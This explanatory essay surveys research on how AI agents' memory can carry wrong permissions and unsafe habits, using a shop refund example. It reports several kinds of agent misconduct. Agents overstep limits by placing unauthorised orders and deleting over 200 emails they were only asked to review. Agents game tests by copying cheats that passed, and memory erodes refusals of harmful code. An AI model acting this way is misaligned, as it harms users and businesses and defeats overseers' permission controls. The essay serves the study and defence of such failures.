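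The lesson might even be wrong about Ana. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents' permission requests and surveyed 115 more. A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful about these requests over time. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than a lasting preference.

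One remedy is to limit who can use each lesson. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a system in which a lesson can be available to everyone, one user, all users of one agent, or only one user working with one agent. If the agent had stored the refund lesson for Ana alone, it would not have used it for Ben. But Ana's authority might cover online orders and not purchases in the shop, so the agent can't tell from the user alone whether the lesson applies.

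### Situated memory

Chen and Cheng (2026), in *Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions*, propose recording the circumstances that determine how a statement should be taken. For example, if someone tells an agent that a meeting can move to Friday, that counts as approval only if the person can change the meeting; otherwise it is advice.

One system writes each memory based on the person's role and the limits of their authority, the priorities of the task, and the stage of the work, including which tools are available. It estimates which evidence later decisions will need and keeps what fits in a limited store. When the agent uses the memory, it checks the current permissions again.

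Chen and Cheng tested parts of this design in simulations. In one, the store had room for either the meeting's new date or a link to the person who could approve the change. A rule based on job title led to the right next action 50% of the time, worse than always keeping the date (62.5%). A rule based on the speaker's actual authority scored 75%. Adding which project the authority covered raised the score to 87.5%, and adding whether the calendar was available raised it to 100%. The researchers built the cases from these same conditions, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the rule would work in an office.

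Three language models did better when they only extracted the facts and a fixed rule chose between the date and the link. With the rule, they were right in 60, 64 and 64 of 64 cases, compared with 40, 48 and 49 when they made the choice themselves.

Another simulation concerned refunds. The memory could hold one note, about a customer's eligibility for either an online or an in-store refund, and the researchers varied which type of refund was more costly to get wrong. A system that learned from the costs of its actions switched notes in 243 of 400 cases, while one that learned only to predict eligibility never switched. The first system had slightly lower total costs, though the difference could be due to chance, but it issued more wrong refunds (40 compared with 24).

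None of the systems issued an unauthorised refund, but they all used the same permission check. The simulation therefore doesn't show how much the check helped, or whether recording Ana's role would have protected Ben. Chen and Cheng propose measuring harmful transfer between domains but have not done so. They also leave open whether agents can work out roles and priorities from incomplete records.

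### When memory creates the permission

Checking permission again helps only if the agent checks a reliable source. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) had one model keep notes on an organisation's changing permissions and another act using only those notes. In one example, a buyer could order lunches and coffee from a supplier, until a later message restricted the buyer to lunches. Then a purchasing record, which could not change permissions, listed the supplier under lunches and reception refreshments. The first model added refreshments to the buyer's permission in its notes, and the second placed an unauthorised order.

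A second model, working from the first model's notes, carried out 0.8% of unauthorised requests when the first model saw the whole history at once and wrote structured notes. The rate was 27.7% when the first model updated its notes message by message without rereading earlier messages. If the notes wrongly showed that an action was allowed, the second model took it in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers corrected the notes, it did so in 1 of 390. An agent that checks permission in its own notes can therefore act without permission if those notes are wrong.

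An agent can also mistake its past actions for permission. When the researchers added the agent's activity log to the history, the models created 171 permission records based only on that log, compared with 4 in a control condition. In the shop, the agent might treat the refunds it has issued for Ben as proof that he can authorise them.

Deleting permissions that had no valid source reduced the share of unauthorised requests carried out from 23.5% to 7.3%, but it also reduced the share of legitimate requests carried out from 93.1% to 53.2%. Rebuilding the notes from the full history every three updates brought these shares to 4.3% and 96.0%, although later updates could introduce new errors.

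### Misevolution

Experience can also weaken safe habits that nobody intended to change. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this misevolution, meaning that an agent's efforts to improve itself lead to unintended and sometimes harmful behaviour. They studied changes to models, tools and workflows as well as memory.

In one memory experiment, a coding agent worked on ordinary software faults for three rounds and summarised its strategies. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code. Without the strategies, it refused 99.4% of requests and produced working harmful code for 0.6%. With them, it refused 54.4%, produced working harmful code for 20.6%, and did neither for the remaining quarter. The experiment compared the strategies only with no memory at all, so it doesn't show whether their content mattered or whether any long coding advice would have had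 the same effect.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 sets of past experiences in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with the actions taken and the feedback received. In over 60% of cases, several leading models of the time then chose actions that had earned good feedback but harmed the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent that had learned to reassure people suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. None of the models made such choices without these experiences. The researchers designed the experiences to make a harmful shortcut look successful, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary experience would lead to harmful choices.

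They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which the agent learned from its own interactions. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe, so a test at round 50 would have given a developer no warning. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

Telling agents to treat memories as references and make their own decisions helped only partly. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the average rate of harmful choices in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

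*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) measured task success and safety in personal assistants that could revise their instructions, memory or tools, and in otherwise identical ones that could not. Learning raised task completion from 35.7% to 47.2%, but the assistants that learned failed 43.9% of safety tests, while the others failed none. The gap is this wide because the researchers searched for tasks where only the learning assistant would fail. Across all the versions of the tasks they tried, the failure rates were 32% for the assistants that learned and 24% for the others. Even by this fairer comparison, an evaluation based only on completed tasks would have favoured the less safe assistants.

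### Copying a cheat that passed

An agent can also pick up bad conduct from other agents' work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer. Vaid told them not to write code designed to satisfy a particular test, and to report any task they could not complete. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone.

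Other agents worked in teams and could read their teammates' code, which the software labelled as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. But models varied widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its runs where it saw an accepted cheat.

Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the cheat had been accepted. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% when it had been accepted. A memory store that keeps bad examples as warnings could therefore teach agents how to cheat.

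The habit of cheating could carry over to new tasks. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. Neither group saw teammates' work on the second problem. But when a new agent received only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

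Vaid's results are therefore stronger evidence about what agents do after seeing a cheat than about the effect of stored notes. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), however, found that cheating spread through a shared memory, but that memory held agents' submissions and results. Complete solutions may pass on a cheat more readily than notes do, although the two studies also used different models.

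### How stakes move the threshold

How sure an agent should be before it reuses a lesson depends on what it is about to do. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, give the example of an agent that saved a delivery address 60 days ago. It can reasonably use the address for routine documents without checking, but should confirm it before sending something valuable. The memory is equally reliable for both deliveries, so no score based on the memory alone can distinguish them.

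A check that is always right is worth making if it costs less than the harm it prevents on average, but real checks can be wrong. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a user lacks authority for refunds, and a wrong refund costs its full value. A check costs $1 and is right 95% of the time, and handing the case to a person costs $5. These invented numbers give the following average costs:

| Size of refund | Act on the lesson | Check first | Hand to a person |
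|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | **$1.00** | $1.39 | $5.00 |
| $500 | $10.00 | **$1.84** | $5.00 |
| $4,000 | $80.00 | $5.34 | **$5.00** |

In every row, the lesson is 98% likely to apply, but the cheapest choice changes. For the $500 refund, skipping the check would usually save a dollar, but the rare mistakes would cost far more. For the $4,000 refund, the check isn't reliable enough to be worth making. Wang and colleagues prove that raising the cost of a mistake can move an agent through the same three decisions.

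The harm from a mistake also depends on whether anyone can undo it. Cerruti and colleagues recount a case from February 2026 in which software condensed an email agent's context and dropped the instruction to confirm before acting. The agent then deleted over 200 messages that its owner had only asked it to review, though confirming first would have taken the owner only a moment.

An employer may want an agent to follow permission rules regardless of the average cost. Ben's $50 refund is unauthorised even if checking costs more than it saves, and many small violations could make the approval rule meaningless. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone may have to set the penalty for each error by hand, and that a poor choice would change when the agent acts or declines.

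### The cost of constant checking

The main objection to checking permission before every reuse is that it would make the agent too slow to be useful. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose. Frequent requests also make each answer less reliable. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most requests are probably safe, but people who nearly always click yes may miss the few that aren't.

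It is reasonable to reserve checks for actions where a mistake would be serious and the result of the check could change the decision. Wang and colleagues built AMV-Guard, a system that chooses checks this way, and tested it on everyday app tasks using memories that were sometimes out of date.

| When the agent checked | Tasks completed | Cases with a harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 35.5% | 18.9% |
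| Before every action that changed something | 11.0% | 6.3% |
| When AMV-Guard chose to | 28.0% | 7.9% |

The objection holds for checking everything, which cut task completion by more than two thirds. Selective checking prevented nearly as much harm and kept most, but not all, of the completed tasks. Some harmful actions still occurred.

A check also has to bring up the relevant information. *SEAM* (2026) tested the effect of asking agents that were about to submit a form whether they should. The question reduced harmful submissions by 5 to 12 percentage points overall, and by 17 to 27 points when the relevant fact was on the page. It made almost no difference when the agent had read the fact several steps earlier.

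In the shop, the refund system could look up Ben's current authority before each payment and send the request to a manager if he has none. That would be safer than relying on the agent's memory or Ben's patience. The agent could then share with every user what it learned about processing refunds, while permission stayed in a record that only the shop's managers could change.
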